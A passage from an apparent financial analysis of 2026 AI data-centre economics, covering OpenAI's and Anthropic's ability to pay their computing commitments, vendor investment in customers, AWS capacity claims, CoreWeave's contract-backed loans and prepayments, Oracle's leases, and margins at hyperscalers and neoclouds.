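| Known commitments | About $690 billion | About $350 billion, or $450 billion if it stays with SpaceX to 2029 |
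| Estimated yearly bill | $107 billion | $87 billion |
| Revenue, yearly rate | About $24 billion (March 2026) | About $33 billion (first half of 2026) |
| Known computing payments | $10 billion to Microsoft in the third quarter of 2026 | About $9 billion in the first half of 2026 |
| Funding | $122 billion round completed in March 2026 | Filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026 |

OpenAI reported revenue of about $2 billion a month when it completed the funding round. Both revenue figures are months old and surely too low by now, but the gap between revenue and computing bills is large. Anthropic spent 55% of its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. To keep an $87 billion bill at that share, it would need revenue of about $158 billion a year, nearly five times its rate in the first half. OpenAI would need about $195 billion, eight times its rate in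 March.

#### The case that they can

The labs' revenue has been growing fast enough to make these multiples conceivable. In the year to mid-2026, Anthropic's revenue grew much faster than its computing bills. If its revenue tripled from the first-half rate and then grew another 60%, it could pay the whole estimated bill while spending the same share of revenue on computing.

They are also paying their current bills. OpenAI paid Microsoft $10 billion in the third quarter, about two-thirds more than its average quarterly payment over the previous year. A customer reserving capacity just in case would probably not use so much of it so soon.

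Investors can cover a shortfall for some time. Both labs have valuations approaching $1 trillion, according to coverage linked from 杨's article. A company worth that much can raise $50 billion by selling about 5% of itself, enough to pay around half a year of either lab's estimated bill. The same coverage reports that they were lobbying S&P for a BBB- rating, the lowest investment grade. With that rating, they could borrow from many lenders that avoid riskier companies.

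Anthropic can also cut its computing bill by giving SpaceX notice, which would end most of its commitment there. Without SpaceX, it would need revenue of about $91 billion, less than three times its first-half rate, to keep computing costs at 55% of revenue.

#### The case that they cannot

The labs' bills are much more certain than their revenue. Most of their users can leave at any time, and the same model is increasingly available from several clouds. OpenAI and Anthropic also compete with each other, so it is risky to assume both will grow as fast as their contracts require. Falling token prices could hold back revenue even if usage keeps rising.

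If growth slowed, the labs would need investors' money more but would find it harder to raise. Their valuations would fall, so they would have to sell larger stakes to raise the same amount. Borrowing could also become harder, because lenders would notice the slowdown too. Both labs were still making losses in September, which was the main obstacle to the credit rating they wanted.

Oracle, Microsoft and AWS are also relying on the same customer, OpenAI. Each may judge that OpenAI can pay for the contract between them, but OpenAI has to be able to pay all three together. It reportedly expects to spend $750 billion on computing by 2030, which is more than its known commitments to the three, and it still considers itself very short of capacity. It may therefore take on more commitments before it has shown that it can pay for the existing ones.

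The case that the labs can pay is stronger for the next year or so. OpenAI's funding round alone would have covered its estimated bill for a year, and both labs have revenue and new money coming in. Payment in later years depends on the labs becoming several times larger, which a backlog figure can't confirm. An investor could reasonably count contracted revenue due within about two years at close to full value and discount the rest. If a lab failed to pay, the seller's loss would depend largely on what other customers would then pay for the chips.

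### Sellers that own part of their customers

Amazon, Google and Microsoft own shares in Anthropic, and Microsoft also owns shares in OpenAI. Critics object that these sellers are funding their own customers, so some of the revenue they report is their own money coming back.

Microsoft's deal with Anthropic, announced in November 2025, is a simple example. Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic committed to spend $30 billion on Azure. Suppose Microsoft invests the full $5 billion and Anthropic spends all of it on Azure.

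| | Microsoft's cash | What its accounts show |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft buys Anthropic shares | −$5 billion | $5 billion of shares |
| Anthropic pays for Azure | +$5 billion | $5 billion of revenue |
| Microsoft pays for chips, power and staff | −$3 billion | $3 billion of costs |
| **Total** | **−$3 billion** | **$2 billion of operating profit and $5 billion of shares** |

The table assumes a 40% operating margin, close to that of Microsoft's main cloud division in the June quarter, and ignores the time between paying for chips and recording their cost. Microsoft has spent a net $3 billion of cash and holds shares that cost $5 billion, which is a bargain if Anthropic thrives. If Anthropic fails and the shares become worthless, Microsoft has lost $3 billion overall, but its cloud business will already have reported a $2 billion profit.

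Rising valuations can also make the seller's net profit look better. In the June quarter, Microsoft recorded a $3.2 billion gain on its investment in Anthropic. It can also report a large gain when other investors put money into OpenAI, even if OpenAI is losing money, because it now records its share of changes in OpenAI's net assets. Microsoft excludes the effect of its OpenAI stake from its adjusted profit, but not the Anthropic gain. Neither kind of gain affects operating profit or backlog.

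The best reply to the critics is that sellers usually invest much less in their customers than those customers have contracted to spend. Microsoft's investment in Anthropic is $5 billion and Anthropic's contract is $30 billion, so Anthropic has to find the other $25 billion elsewhere. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI by 2025, and it received nearly twice that from OpenAI in the year to June 2026 alone.

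Suppliers in other industries also finance their customers, and this works well if the customer sells something people want. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's customers paid it nearly twice what it spent on computing and infrastructure. That money doesn't come from its shareholders, although some comes from companies that also sell to Anthropic and use its models.

The objection is stronger for Amazon. In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, most of it subject to conditions, while OpenAI was expanding its AWS commitment to $138 billion. Amazon could provide more than a third of the money that OpenAI has promised to pay it. Contracts like this should be discounted in proportion to the seller's share of the funding, because that part of the backlog isn't evidence of outside demand.

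The reply also leaves out money from other investors. If a fund buys OpenAI shares and OpenAI uses the cash to pay Microsoft, Microsoft earns real revenue that it didn't fund itself. But the cash still doesn't come from customers who want to use a model, and it will stop if investors lose confidence. The labs' revenue from their own customers is therefore a better test of demand than the share of their funding that came from the companies selling them computing capacity.

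### What "sold out" means at Amazon

In October, Jassy said on a podcast that AWS's capacity for 2026 was sold out and 2027 was "largely sold out", along with "a good chunk" of 2028, according to The Information's *AWS Largely Sold Out Of Capacity Into 2028, Jassy Says*. He was referring to the large blocks that customers reserve in advance. Amazon keeps some capacity back for on-demand customers, for Bedrock and for EC2, its ordinary server rental service.

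So even if the statement is true, new customers may still be able to rent from AWS before 2028, some AWS machines may sit idle, and Amazon may not have earned the revenue yet. Customers may reserve more than they use, as some AI startups apparently did when they rented servers elsewhere and later sublet them. How much Amazon would lose if customers changed their minds depends on their contracts, and Jassy didn't describe the terms or prices.

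Much of the capacity he was talking about doesn't exist yet. Amazon usually buys servers only a few months before it needs them, so "2027 is largely sold out" means customers have reserved most of what Amazon plans to have available. Amazon still has to find the power and finish the buildings. According to October media reports linked in 叶's *远期需求旺盛！亚马逊AWS今明年产能都已被抢空，连2028年的算力都快没了*, AWS was short of electricity and had billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips sitting in warehouses. If sites open late, Amazon could miss its revenue forecast even with all its capacity sold.

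There is independent evidence that capacity is tight. InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold Out Through 2027, With On Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026) reports that engineers discussing Jassy's remarks said they had trouble getting even ordinary on-demand EC2 servers and had met similar shortages at other cloud companies. These are anecdotes, but the engineers have no reason to exaggerate demand for Amazon's benefit. Their accounts also suggest that the capacity Amazon holds back is in short supply.

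Jassy, by contrast, has an interest in persuading investors that the spending is justified. In the same podcast he said Amazon "could invest a lot more and it wouldn’t be a bad use of capital", according to Reuters' *Amazon cloud capacity sold out through 2027, CEO Jassy says* (2026). Being sold out is weak support for that, because a seller can fill any site by charging too little. And if OpenAI and Anthropic hold many of the large blocks for 2027, Amazon's claim to be sold out and much of its backlog depend on the same two customers.

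## Paying for capacity before it earns: neoclouds and Oracle

A signed contract helps a seller forecast revenue, but the seller still has to buy the chips before the customer pays rent on them. Amazon can cover much of that spending with cash from its retail business and older cloud services, but CoreWeave has no such business. Its free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026 was minus $7.5 billion, a shortfall twice its revenue, according to *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). CoreWeave had to raise the difference from outside, and the cost of that financing reduces the return on the site.

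### The sources of money and the order of repayment

The table lists what each type of financing has recently cost CoreWeave. Most of the rates come from the company's filing for the first quarter of 2026 (CoreWeave, 2026).

| Source | Cost to CoreWeave | Position if things go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations | No interest | Nobody to repay |
| Loans secured on chips and a customer contract | 7% to 15% | First claim on that deal's cash and chips |
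| Supplier finance | About 10% | Claim on the parent company |
| Data-centre leases | About 10% | Rent continues while CoreWeave uses the building |
| Customer prepayments | Any discount on the rent | Claim for service not yet delivered |
| Unsecured bonds | 9.75% in April 2026, 17.9% in late November | Share of what the secured lenders leave |
| Convertible notes | About 2%, plus a right to shares | The same as unsecured bonds |
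| New shares | No fixed payment | Last |

A secured lender can take particular assets if the borrower doesn't pay. An unsecured lender has only a general claim on the company, so it charges more. Convertible notes look cheap because their holders can swap them for shares if the share price rises, but existing shareholders then give up part of their gain.

In April, CoreWeave sold $2.75 billion of unsecured notes that pay 9.75% a year until 2031, according to Kirkland & Ellis (2026), the law firm that advised it. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) reported in *CoreWeave* that the notes traded at about 74 cents on the dollar by 25 November. A buyer at that price earns 17.9% a year if CoreWeave repays in full. CoreWeave still pays 9.75% on these notes, but it would probably have to offer close to 17.9% on new ones.

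Selling shares has also become a more expensive way to raise money. In January CoreWeave sold Nvidia $2.0 billion of shares at $87.20 each. By 10 November its market value was $22.4 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *CoreWeave CEO reveals $9 billion in customer prepayments funding GPU buildout* (2026). That is roughly $40 a share. CoreWeave has set up a programme to sell up to 35 million new shares. At $40 each, they would raise $1.4 billion, less than half what they would have raised at January's price.

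When CoreWeave leases a data centre, the landlord pays for the building and CoreWeave pays for the chips. At the end of September, CoreWeave owed about $18.7 billion on operating leases in addition to its debt, up from $8.2 billion nine months earlier, according to *CoreWeave's $132.5B backlog waits on 2.9 GW of power* (Sean, 2026). In March it had also signed leases that hadn't yet started, with at least $40.7 billion in future rent. In one circular arrangement, CoreWeave lent a data-centre company money at 13% to buy power and cooling equipment, and pays that company for the same kind of equipment at implied rates of 13% and 15%.

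### A loan secured on a customer contract

CoreWeave buys chips mainly with delayed draw term loans (DDTLs), which it can draw in stages up to an agreed limit. The largest recent one is DDTL 4.0, an $8.5 billion loan from March 2026, reportedly secured on contracts with Meta.

CoreWeave set up a separate subsidiary, CoreWeave Compute Acquisition Co. VIII, to borrow the money. The lenders have first claim on nearly everything the subsidiary owns, and on CoreWeave's shares in it, so they can take over the whole deal if it fails. The subsidiary can't borrow elsewhere or pay money to its parent except as the loan agreement allows. The loan is non-recourse, so, with a few exceptions, the lenders can't require the parent to repay it.

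The subsidiary can then draw the money until the end of June 2027 to buy and install equipment. The amount it can draw depends on the price of the equipment and on whether the expected rent covers the repayments. *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts the limit for this loan at 90% of the equipment's cost, and the parent has to provide the rest. The subsidiary also pays 0.5% a year on money it has not yet drawn.

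About half of the loan carries a floating interest rate, 2.25 percentage points above SOFR, the standard overnight rate for borrowing dollars. Once CoreWeave can no longer draw on the loan, it must buy protection against rising rates on at least 95% of this part. The rest carries a fixed rate when drawn.

Once the site is running, the customer's payments go into the deal's own account. The lenders collect interest and principal from it before the parent receives anything. The subsidiary keeps about three months of payments and running costs in reserve and repays principal monthly, starting by mid-2027 and finishing in March 2032.

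The $100 machine earns $30 a year for five years, after running costs. To see who bears the risk, suppose lenders provide $90 of its price at 7% and the parent provides the other $10. Repaying the loan in equal installments over five years takes about $22 a year, which leaves the parent about $8. The table adds up the payments in four cases, assuming the chips are worth nothing if the customer leaves.

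| | Cash from the machine | Lenders collect on $90 | Parent collects on $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer pays as agreed | $150 | $110 | $40 |
| Rent falls from $35 to $28 | $115 | $110 | $5 |
| Customer leaves after three years, no guarantee | $90 | $66 | $24 |
| Customer leaves after three years, parent guarantees the loan | $90 | $106 | −$16 |

If rent falls by 20%, the parent loses half of its money and the lenders lose nothing. If the customer leaves early, the guarantee matters most. Without it, the lenders bear the loss, while the parent has already made a profit.

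CoreWeave usually does guarantee its subsidiaries' loans. Cape Fear Advisors read the agreements for all seven of CoreWeave's contract loans and found that the parent guarantees all but DDTL 4.0 and part of DDTL 3.0. At the end of September, $41.6 billion of CoreWeave's debt, almost nine-tenths of the total, was recourse to the company. The subsidiaries therefore give each group of lenders first claim on its own deal but do little to protect CoreWeave if a deal fails.

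#### Why the customer sets the price

Contract lenders care more about who is renting the chips than about CoreWeave. At the end of March, CoreWeave's effective interest rate was 7% on DDTL 4.0 and 9% on DDTL 3.0, which it raised to serve OpenAI. The two loans date from different times, so the customer may not explain the whole difference. The effect is clearer within a single loan, DDTL 2.0, which finances up to 90% of the equipment for customers with investment-grade credit ratings. For other customers it finances 60%, at 13 percentage points above SOFR.

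In November CoreWeave told analysts that its next contract loan would cover more than 90% of the equipment's cost and yield 7% to 7.5%. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Bloomberg reported that the loan would be about $4.5 billion and backed by another Meta contract. Meta's five-year notes, sold the same month, pay 5.85%. Lenders were therefore asking only 1.15 to 1.65 percentage points more to lend against Meta's contract than to lend to Meta, even though CoreWeave's unsecured notes yielded 17.9%.

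The contract lenders accept that low rate because they have a claim on the safest part of the income. The parent's creditors and shareholders get the rest and want a higher return for it, so the business as a whole is no less risky. For an outsider, the combined cost of funding is the better measure of a site. If 90% of the money costs 7.25% and the parent's 10% costs 17.9%, the average is 8.3%. If a weaker customer allows a loan for only 70%, at an assumed 9%, and the parent supplies the other 30% at the same 17.9%, the average rises to 11.7%. The one-gigawatt site from the earlier example would then need about $11.4 billion of revenue a year instead of $10.3 billion.

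#### Delays, breaches and changed terms

Lenders can rely on the customer's payments only as long as CoreWeave delivers the capacity. CoreWeave describes 98% of its revenue as committed take-or-pay, but customers owe the money only for capacity that it has made available. If an event outside CoreWeave's control delays a site by 30 days, OpenAI can cancel the order and reclaim any unused prepayment. Meta has a similar right after a delay whose length is not disclosed in the filing.

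If CoreWeave breaches a customer contract badly enough that the customer has the right to leave, the lenders on the four newest loans can keep all the deal's cash instead of passing any to the parent. CoreWeave says it is complying with its loan terms, and it has disclosed no such event.

The customer and CoreWeave might also agree to change a contract, for example by cutting the rent. Under DDTL 2.1, this does not reduce the repayments unless the lenders consent. Without their consent, the parent has to cover the shortfall from other funds, as in the second row of the table.

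#### When the contract ends

If the contract lasts as long as the loan, the subsidiary ends up with no debt and chips that are about five years old. The parent keeps any later rent, minus running costs. If nobody wants the chips by then, the parent loses only that hoped-for rent, because payments under the contract have already covered the loan.

If a customer contract ends before the loan it backs, the borrower must repay the rest from rent that no customer has promised. CoreWeave's earlier contract-backed loans avoided this risk, but DDTL 5.5, a $2.6 billion loan it closed in August 2026, does not. The loan lasts about five years, longer than the contracts behind it, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $2.6 Billion Loan Facility* (2026). The lenders protect themselves by financing no more than 70% of the capital spending.

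The newer loan suits CoreWeave because short contracts pay well in a shortage. CoreWeave says new four- and five-year contracts bring in $20 million to $25 million per megawatt a year, and short ones roughly twice that. At those prices, a year or two of rent could repay most of a 70% loan. But if rents fall before CoreWeave finds the next customer, it still owes the rest, because the parent company guarantees this loan.

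The buildings are a longer commitment than the chips or the loans. CoreWeave's operating leases had an average of 11 years left in March, roughly twice the length of a long customer contract. Even if CoreWeave repays every chip loan on time, it has to fill the same buildings with a second and perhaps a third set of chips, and finance those too.

### CoreWeave's third quarter of 2026

CoreWeave reported its results on 10 November. The table draws on accounts of those results by EconoTimes, Sean, Global Data Center Hub and Dina (2026), in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*.

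| | Third quarter of 2026 | Earlier figure |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.66 billion | $1.37 billion a year earlier |
| Operating income | $207 million | Losses in the three previous quarters |
| Net interest | $846 million | $310 million a year earlier |
| Net loss | $709 million | $110 million a year earlier |
| Debt at the end of September | $46.9 billion | $21.4 billion at the end of 2025 |
| Backlog at the end of September | $132.5 billion | About $104 billion in June |
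| Capex planned for 2026 | $37 billion to $39 billion | At least $35 billion in the previous plan |
| Power in operation | Just over 1.7 gigawatts | About half as much at the start of 2026 |
| Power under contract | Just over 4.6 gigawatts | About 3.7 gigawatts in June |

CoreWeave's operating income covered only about a quarter of its interest, partly because the company borrows for equipment before customers pay for it. But CoreWeave adds some of the interest on unfinished sites to the cost of the assets, so it doesn't appear on the income statement. In the first quarter, this was $97 million, nearly a fifth of its total interest.

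Growth alone won't soon enable CoreWeave to cover its interest from operating profit. The company expects interest of $1.05 billion to $1.15 billion in the fourth quarter, or about $4.4 billion at an annual rate. It expects to end the year with annualized revenue of $20 billion to $21 billion. Interest would then take about 21 cents of each dollar of revenue, only slightly less than the 23 cents in the third quarter. To cover its interest, CoreWeave has to keep more of each dollar as operating profit or borrow more cheaply.

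Some evidence suggests that it will. In the third quarter CoreWeave earned roughly $9 million a year for each megawatt in operation. Its year-end forecasts imply about $11 million, and its new long contracts pay at least $20 million. CoreWeave raised its revenue forecast without raising its forecast for power in operation, which suggests that the improvement comes mainly from higher prices and a more profitable mix of contracts, as Global Data Center Hub noted. Some of those prices depend on the shortage, and only the long contracts would preserve them after it ended.

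The backlog equals about nine years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, and CoreWeave can't earn most of it in the buildings it has open. About 2.9 gigawatts of its contracted power is not yet in use. Sean calculated that bringing all of it into use would take more than three and a half years at the third quarter's pace of about 200 megawatts. CoreWeave will probably go faster as large sites open, but it has already committed to many of the leases, and it will owe interest on any equipment it buys for the sites before they open.

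The principal that CoreWeave has to repay in 2027 also rose between June and September, from $6.2 billion to $11.0 billion. Cape Fear Advisors estimated that 43% to 62% of this falls outside the contract loans, so the parent company can't count on a particular customer's payments to cover it.

### Why CoreWeave turned to its customers

CoreWeave's debt rose by a net $25.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Unsecured bonds and convertible notes at the parent provided $14.5 billion of that, more than any other source. In November the chief financial officer, Nitin Agrawal, said that "at current yields" CoreWeave did not intend to issue more unsecured debt at the parent company through 2027.

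SemiAnalysis estimated that a typical five-year contract locks in an internal rate of return in the teens, so a neocloud that borrowed the whole cost at a yield of 17.9% would lose money on most such contracts. CoreWeave could afford to borrow a small part of the cost at that rate, but lenders might take a large new issue as a sign of distress. *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat* (Wheatley, 2026) reported that the company's shares had already fallen by more than 40% in a month before the results, as investors feared that rising interest rates were making money harder to raise.

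Customers can provide the same money more cheaply. Suppose Meta owes CoreWeave $100 in a year. At an interest rate of 5.85%, Meta would be willing to pay up to about $94 now instead. If CoreWeave would otherwise have to borrow at 17.9%, it would be better off receiving anything above about $85 now. Both companies therefore gain from an early payment between those figures. The chip shortage also gives CoreWeave the bargaining power to ask for early payment, as it has given other neoclouds.

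CoreWeave said that customers had prepaid on 70% of its deals in 2026. In the third quarter, its balance of customer payments for future service rose by $2.1 billion, more than its total operating cash flow of $2.0 billion. It expected about $9 billion more in prepayments and deposits over the following three months. Over $3 billion of that was for equipment already in operation, which suggests that some customers were paying early for capacity they already had. CoreWeave hasn't said what discounts it gave in return, so outsiders can't calculate what the money cost it.

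Prepayments have two drawbacks that a debt figure doesn't show. A customer that has already paid will bring in revenue later but no cash, while CoreWeave still has to pay for electricity, rent and interest. CoreWeave may also have to refund a prepayment after spending the money on chips. Cape Fear Advisors found that in the third quarter CoreWeave moved $1.9 billion of prepaid money out of deferred revenue "as contracts became cancellable". Some of this money is therefore less certain than a non-refundable payment, though the change doesn't mean that customers have cancelled.

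CoreWeave also can't borrow against money a customer has already paid. Where the loan terms are public, lenders subtract those payments when they value a contract. If a customer prepays half of a $100 contract, only the other $50 can support a loan. A forecast that adds every prepayment to loans based on the full contract value will overstate how much CoreWeave can raise.

#### Whether the plan covers 2027

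CoreWeave expects contract loans, prepayments, supplier finance and its own cash to cover most of its funding needs through 2027. It says contract loans can finance 70% to 100% of the capital spending on a deal. Agrawal projected less than $5 billion of new debt at the parent company.

The midpoint of CoreWeave's 2026 capex forecast is $38 billion. If it spends the same in 2027 and contract loans cover 90% of that, it would need about $4 billion from other sources, plus $5 billion to $7 billion to repay principal not covered by those loans. The total of $9 billion to $11 billion is close to the prepayments it expects over three months. If the loans cover only 70%, the total would be $16 billion to $18 billion, and the prepayments would cover only about half of it.

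The plan looks workable if CoreWeave signs customers like Meta and customers continue to prepay. It is much riskier if most new business comes from young AI companies, because lenders will finance a smaller share of the equipment used to serve them. CoreWeave could then slow its building, but it would still owe rent on the data centres it had leased.

Suppliers are already financing part of the gap. Supplier finance with a claim on the parent rose from $4.2 billion to $6.9 billion in the third quarter. It lets CoreWeave install equipment before paying in full, but the supplier can demand payment from the parent whether or not the customer pays. CoreWeave can therefore add to what the parent owes without breaking its promise not to sell unsecured bonds.

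### Nebius relied more on shareholders

Nebius started with cash, whereas CoreWeave relied on loans. Nebius is what remained of the Dutch parent of Yandex, the Russian internet company, after the group sold its Russian business in 2024. In September 2025, days after signing a contract with Microsoft worth at least $17.4 billion, Nebius raised about $4 billion from new shares and convertible notes. It also planned to borrow against the Microsoft contract, so it differs from CoreWeave in how much it relies on debt.

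Nebius doesn't have to pay shareholders interest or return their investment on a fixed date, so their money requires no payments in a quarter when a site opens late. But shareholders expect a higher return than lenders, and a company that relies on them has to sell more of itself each time it builds. Convertible notes fall between shares and ordinary debt. Their holders become shareholders if the share price rises, but if it falls and stays low, Nebius has to repay the notes in cash, possibly when new shares would raise little.

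This mix makes Nebius less likely to run out of money in a short slump, but it doesn't make the chips more profitable. Nebius looks better in a comparison of the two companies' net losses partly because the return its shareholders require isn't counted as an expense.

### Oracle borrows for a few very large customers

Oracle has a profitable software business, so lenders don't have to rely only on its AI contracts for repayment. But between June and August 2026, its capex was $28.5 billion, which was $9.2 billion more than its revenue. Oracle also has running costs, so its free cash flow was probably much lower than minus $9.2 billion, unless customers prepaid very large sums.

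Oracle already had more than $100 billion of debt at the end of November 2025. In February 2026 it announced it would raise $45 billion to $50 billion during the year, about half by borrowing and half by selling shares and securities that convert into shares. At the latest rate, Oracle would spend more than that on capex in two quarters.

Oracle's lease commitments may be even larger. By November 2025 it had signed $248 billion of leases that hadn't yet started, nearly all for data centres, with terms of 15 to 19 years. Its contract with OpenAI reportedly lasts about five years, so Oracle faces the same problem as CoreWeave when a contract ends, on a bigger scale.

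These leases also give Oracle the same role that Meta has in CoreWeave's loans. A developer borrows to build a campus, and its lenders rely on Oracle's promise to pay rent. Oracle, in turn, relies on payments from its customer OpenAI. The developer's loan stays out of Oracle's debt, but Oracle would still owe the rent if OpenAI stopped paying.

The Jupiter campus in New Mexico shows how a delay can affect everyone in this chain. On 24 September, Oracle notified the developer, STACK Infrastructure, that events outside its control might affect the project, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Cape Fear Advisors. Oracle wanted to defer its payments if the campus was not ready in 2028. The Financial Times reported that the $18 billion of loans tied to the campus were trading at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar, a loss of roughly $1.6 billion to $2.0 billion for lenders who sold. Oracle said such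 notices did not in themselves establish a delay. Deferring payments would protect Oracle from paying for a building it couldn't use, but such protections leave more of the risk with the developer's lenders, who may charge more for the next campus.

Rating agencies have focused on Oracle's customers as well as its debt. Moody's warned in September 2025 that Oracle's new contracts depended on a small number of AI companies, and S&P has since lowered Oracle's rating, partly for the same reason. Investors have also begun to group Oracle with the neoclouds. Oracle's shares fell along with the neoclouds' in October because of worries about CoreWeave's debt, according to coverage linked from Wheatley's article.

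Oracle's bondholders are still better protected than CoreWeave's. They have a claim on a company that has built up software customers over decades, and those customers will keep paying even if an AI contract fails. But because Oracle has borrowed against the whole company, a failed contract could use up software profits that its shareholders would otherwise have received.

Oracle has recently moved towards contracts in which customers prepay or supply the hardware, which should reduce how much it has to borrow for new business. Oracle still has to finance the sites it has already promised to OpenAI and others, and a further credit downgrade would make new loans for those sites more expensive.

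## Comparing returns at hyperscalers and neoclouds

AWS and CoreWeave both rent out Nvidia's chips, but AWS makes about 39 cents of operating profit on each dollar of revenue, while CoreWeave makes about 6. Operating profit excludes interest, so CoreWeave's expensive borrowing doesn't directly explain the gap, and subtracting interest makes it wider.

### The latest margins

The table gives each seller's latest available quarter. The AWS figures come from Amazon, Google Cloud's from Xinhua and CoreWeave's from Dina. Microsoft's come from 杨 (2026), in *微软 2027 财年 Q1 财报*, Nebius's from 金融界's *股价跳水！Nebius(NBIS.US)全年营收指引不及预期、明年资本开支指引超400亿美元，难缓AI支出融资担忧* (2026), and Oracle's profit and margin from AlphaSense's *Oracle Corp Earnings*. The margin for DigitalOcean, a smaller cloud company, comes from Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *What Is the Point of the Neoclouds?*

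| Seller | Quarter | Revenue | Operating profit | Operating margin | Margin after interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Agents and Infra division | Jul–Sep 2026 | $76.8 billion | $40.6 billion | 53% | n/a |
| Oracle, whole company, adjusted | Jun–Aug 2026 | $19.3 billion | $8.2 billion | 42% | n/a |
| AWS | Jul–Sep 2026 | $46.0 billion | $17.8 billion | 39% | n/a |
| Google Cloud | Jul–Sep 2026 | $30.7 billion | $11.1 billion | 36% | n/a |
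| DigitalOcean | Apr–Jun 2026 | n/a | n/a | 10% | n/a |
| CoreWeave | Jul–Sep 2026 | $3.66 billion | $207 million | 6% | −17% |
| Nebius | Jul–Sep 2026 | $981 million | $50 million | 5% | −6% |

The top two rows are poor guides to the cloud business's profitability. Microsoft's new division combines Azure with its very profitable office software, and Oracle's figure covers all its software and leaves out some costs. Microsoft's previous cloud division was narrower and had a margin of 41.3% in the year to June 2026, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

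Amazon doesn't charge AWS interest, but even if AWS bore the interest on all of Amazon's long-term debt, its margin would fall only from 39% to 35%. Amazon had $128.9 billion of that debt in June. At 5.85%, the rate Meta recently agreed to pay on five-year notes, the interest would be about $1.9 billion a quarter.

Neoclouds tend to promote adjusted EBITDA. Nebius's was $465.8 million in the third quarter, according to Telecompaper, or 47% of revenue. This is higher than AWS's 39% margin only because it excludes depreciation on the chips.

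### What explains the gap

Start-up costs probably explain much of the gap before interest, because a neocloud incurs many of a new site's costs before the site earns revenue. Nebius's operating margin rose from −30% in the second quarter to 5% in the third. Its chips and buildings can't have become that much cheaper in three months, so the improvement must have come mainly from revenue catching up with costs, along with higher prices.

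CoreWeave improved too. In the second quarter it had an operating loss of $49 million on revenue of $2,575 million, according to its *Record Second Quarter Revenue and Revenue Backlog Highlight Unprecedented Demand* (2026). In the third quarter its revenue rose by $1.09 billion and its operating result improved by $256 million, so it kept about 24 cents of each extra dollar of revenue. That is four times its average margin, though still well below AWS's. Outsiders can't measure this effect precisely, because no company reports its start-up costs separately and CoreWeave also raised its prices in July.

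Renting buildings lowers a neocloud's operating margin because the rent includes the landlord's interest and profit. Suppose the owner of the example one-gigawatt site collects $12 billion a year and depreciates its $15 billion of buildings, power and cooling by $0.75 billion a year. A tenant would pay about $1.76 billion a year for the same facilities to give a landlord a 10% return over 20 years. With the same customers, renting would therefore cut the operating margin from 34% to 25%. Outsiders can estimate this effect fairly well because companies publish their lease costs. Cape Fear Advisors found that one landlord building for CoreWeave had borrowed at 9.875%, and CoreWeave's rent has to cover that interest.

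Cape Fear Advisors argues more generally that a seller's margin depends on how much of the underlying equipment it owns. Its best evidence is Rackspace, an older hosting company. Rackspace's business reselling the clouds of Amazon, Microsoft and Google makes 4.7 cents of profit per dollar of revenue before head-office costs, while its business running customers' systems in its own data centres makes 21.8 cents. But reselling needs very little capital, so it could earn a better return on the money invested. The comparison is also weak evidence about AI, which is a small part of either business.

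In-house chips could be worth as much as owning the buildings. In the earlier example, paying a chip designer's 55% margin instead of Nvidia's 70% cut the cost of a gigawatt by $4.7 billion. Spread over five years, that saving lowers depreciation by about $0.9 billion a year, or 8 points of margin on $12 billion of revenue. Outsiders can't check whether Amazon saves that much, because they don't know what share of AWS's AI work runs on Trainium, what each chip costs or how much of the saving goes to customers in lower prices.

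A broad spread of customers also helps, because small customers have less power to bargain down the price. Filings sometimes give the share of revenue from the largest customers, but not their discounts. 金融界 reported that Nebius is trying to broaden its business and recently signed its first multi-year contracts with the software companies Databricks, Datadog, Palantir and Snowflake.

Besides renting out machines, AWS sells storage, databases and access to models, and these services may explain more of its margin than any other factor listed. Outsiders have to rely on analysts' estimates of how much they contribute.

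### Why AWS's margin isn't an AI margin

AI probably brought in only about a tenth of AWS's revenue in early 2026. Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that Bedrock accounted for 4% of all AWS revenue and 37% of its AI revenue, which implies that AI's share was about 11%. That share has probably risen since.

AWS's overall margin of 38% that quarter is consistent with almost any margin on AI. Its other services would have needed a margin of about 43% if AI had made no operating profit, and 36% if AI had earned 55%, the estimate for Bedrock. Neither figure is implausible for an established cloud company.

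Figures for AI alone are rare, but one is available for Oracle. In the quarter to August 2025, it made about $125 million of gross profit on roughly $900 million of revenue from renting out servers with Nvidia chips, a gross margin of 14%. Chang and Chen give these figures in *Oracle's cloud business reportedly posts just 14% gross margin despite AI demand*, citing a report in The Information based on internal documents. Oracle declined to comment. The margin after overheads must have been lower.

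Oracle's figure is more than a year old and predates the 2026 shortage, which raised rents. It probably also includes start-up costs, since new sites were still lowering Oracle's gross margin in the summer of 2026. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put the usual gross margin on bare machines at about 30%, roughly double Oracle's. But Oracle's figure shows that an established company with a profitable older business can earn a neocloud's margin on its AI rentals.

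None of the large clouds publishes a return on its AI capacity alone, and calculating one would require dividing shared costs. An AWS customer may rent GPUs for one project and store data for ten others in the same building. Amazon would have to decide how much of the cost of the building, network and sales staff to assign to AI, and a different choice could change the calculated return by many percentage points.

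### What dearer money adds

The cost of capital affects the price a seller has to charge. The table repeats the calculation for the example site at three costs of capital.

| | 6% cost of capital | 10% | 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers and networking | $7.1 billion | $7.9 billion | $8.3 billion |
| Buildings, power and cooling | $1.3 billion | $1.8 billion | $2.0 billion |
| Running costs | $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion |
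| **Revenue needed each year** | **$9.6 billion** | **$10.9 billion** | **$11.5 billion** |
| Price per chip-hour with 90% sold | $2.90 | $3.28 | $3.47 |
| Operating margin at that revenue | 17% | 27% | 31% |

For an identical site, an owner whose capital costs 12% needs about a fifth more revenue than one whose capital costs 6%, or $1.9 billion more a year. If competition pushed annual revenue down to $10.5 billion, both would earn a return of just under 9%. That return would not cover the first owner's cost of capital, but the second could keep building.

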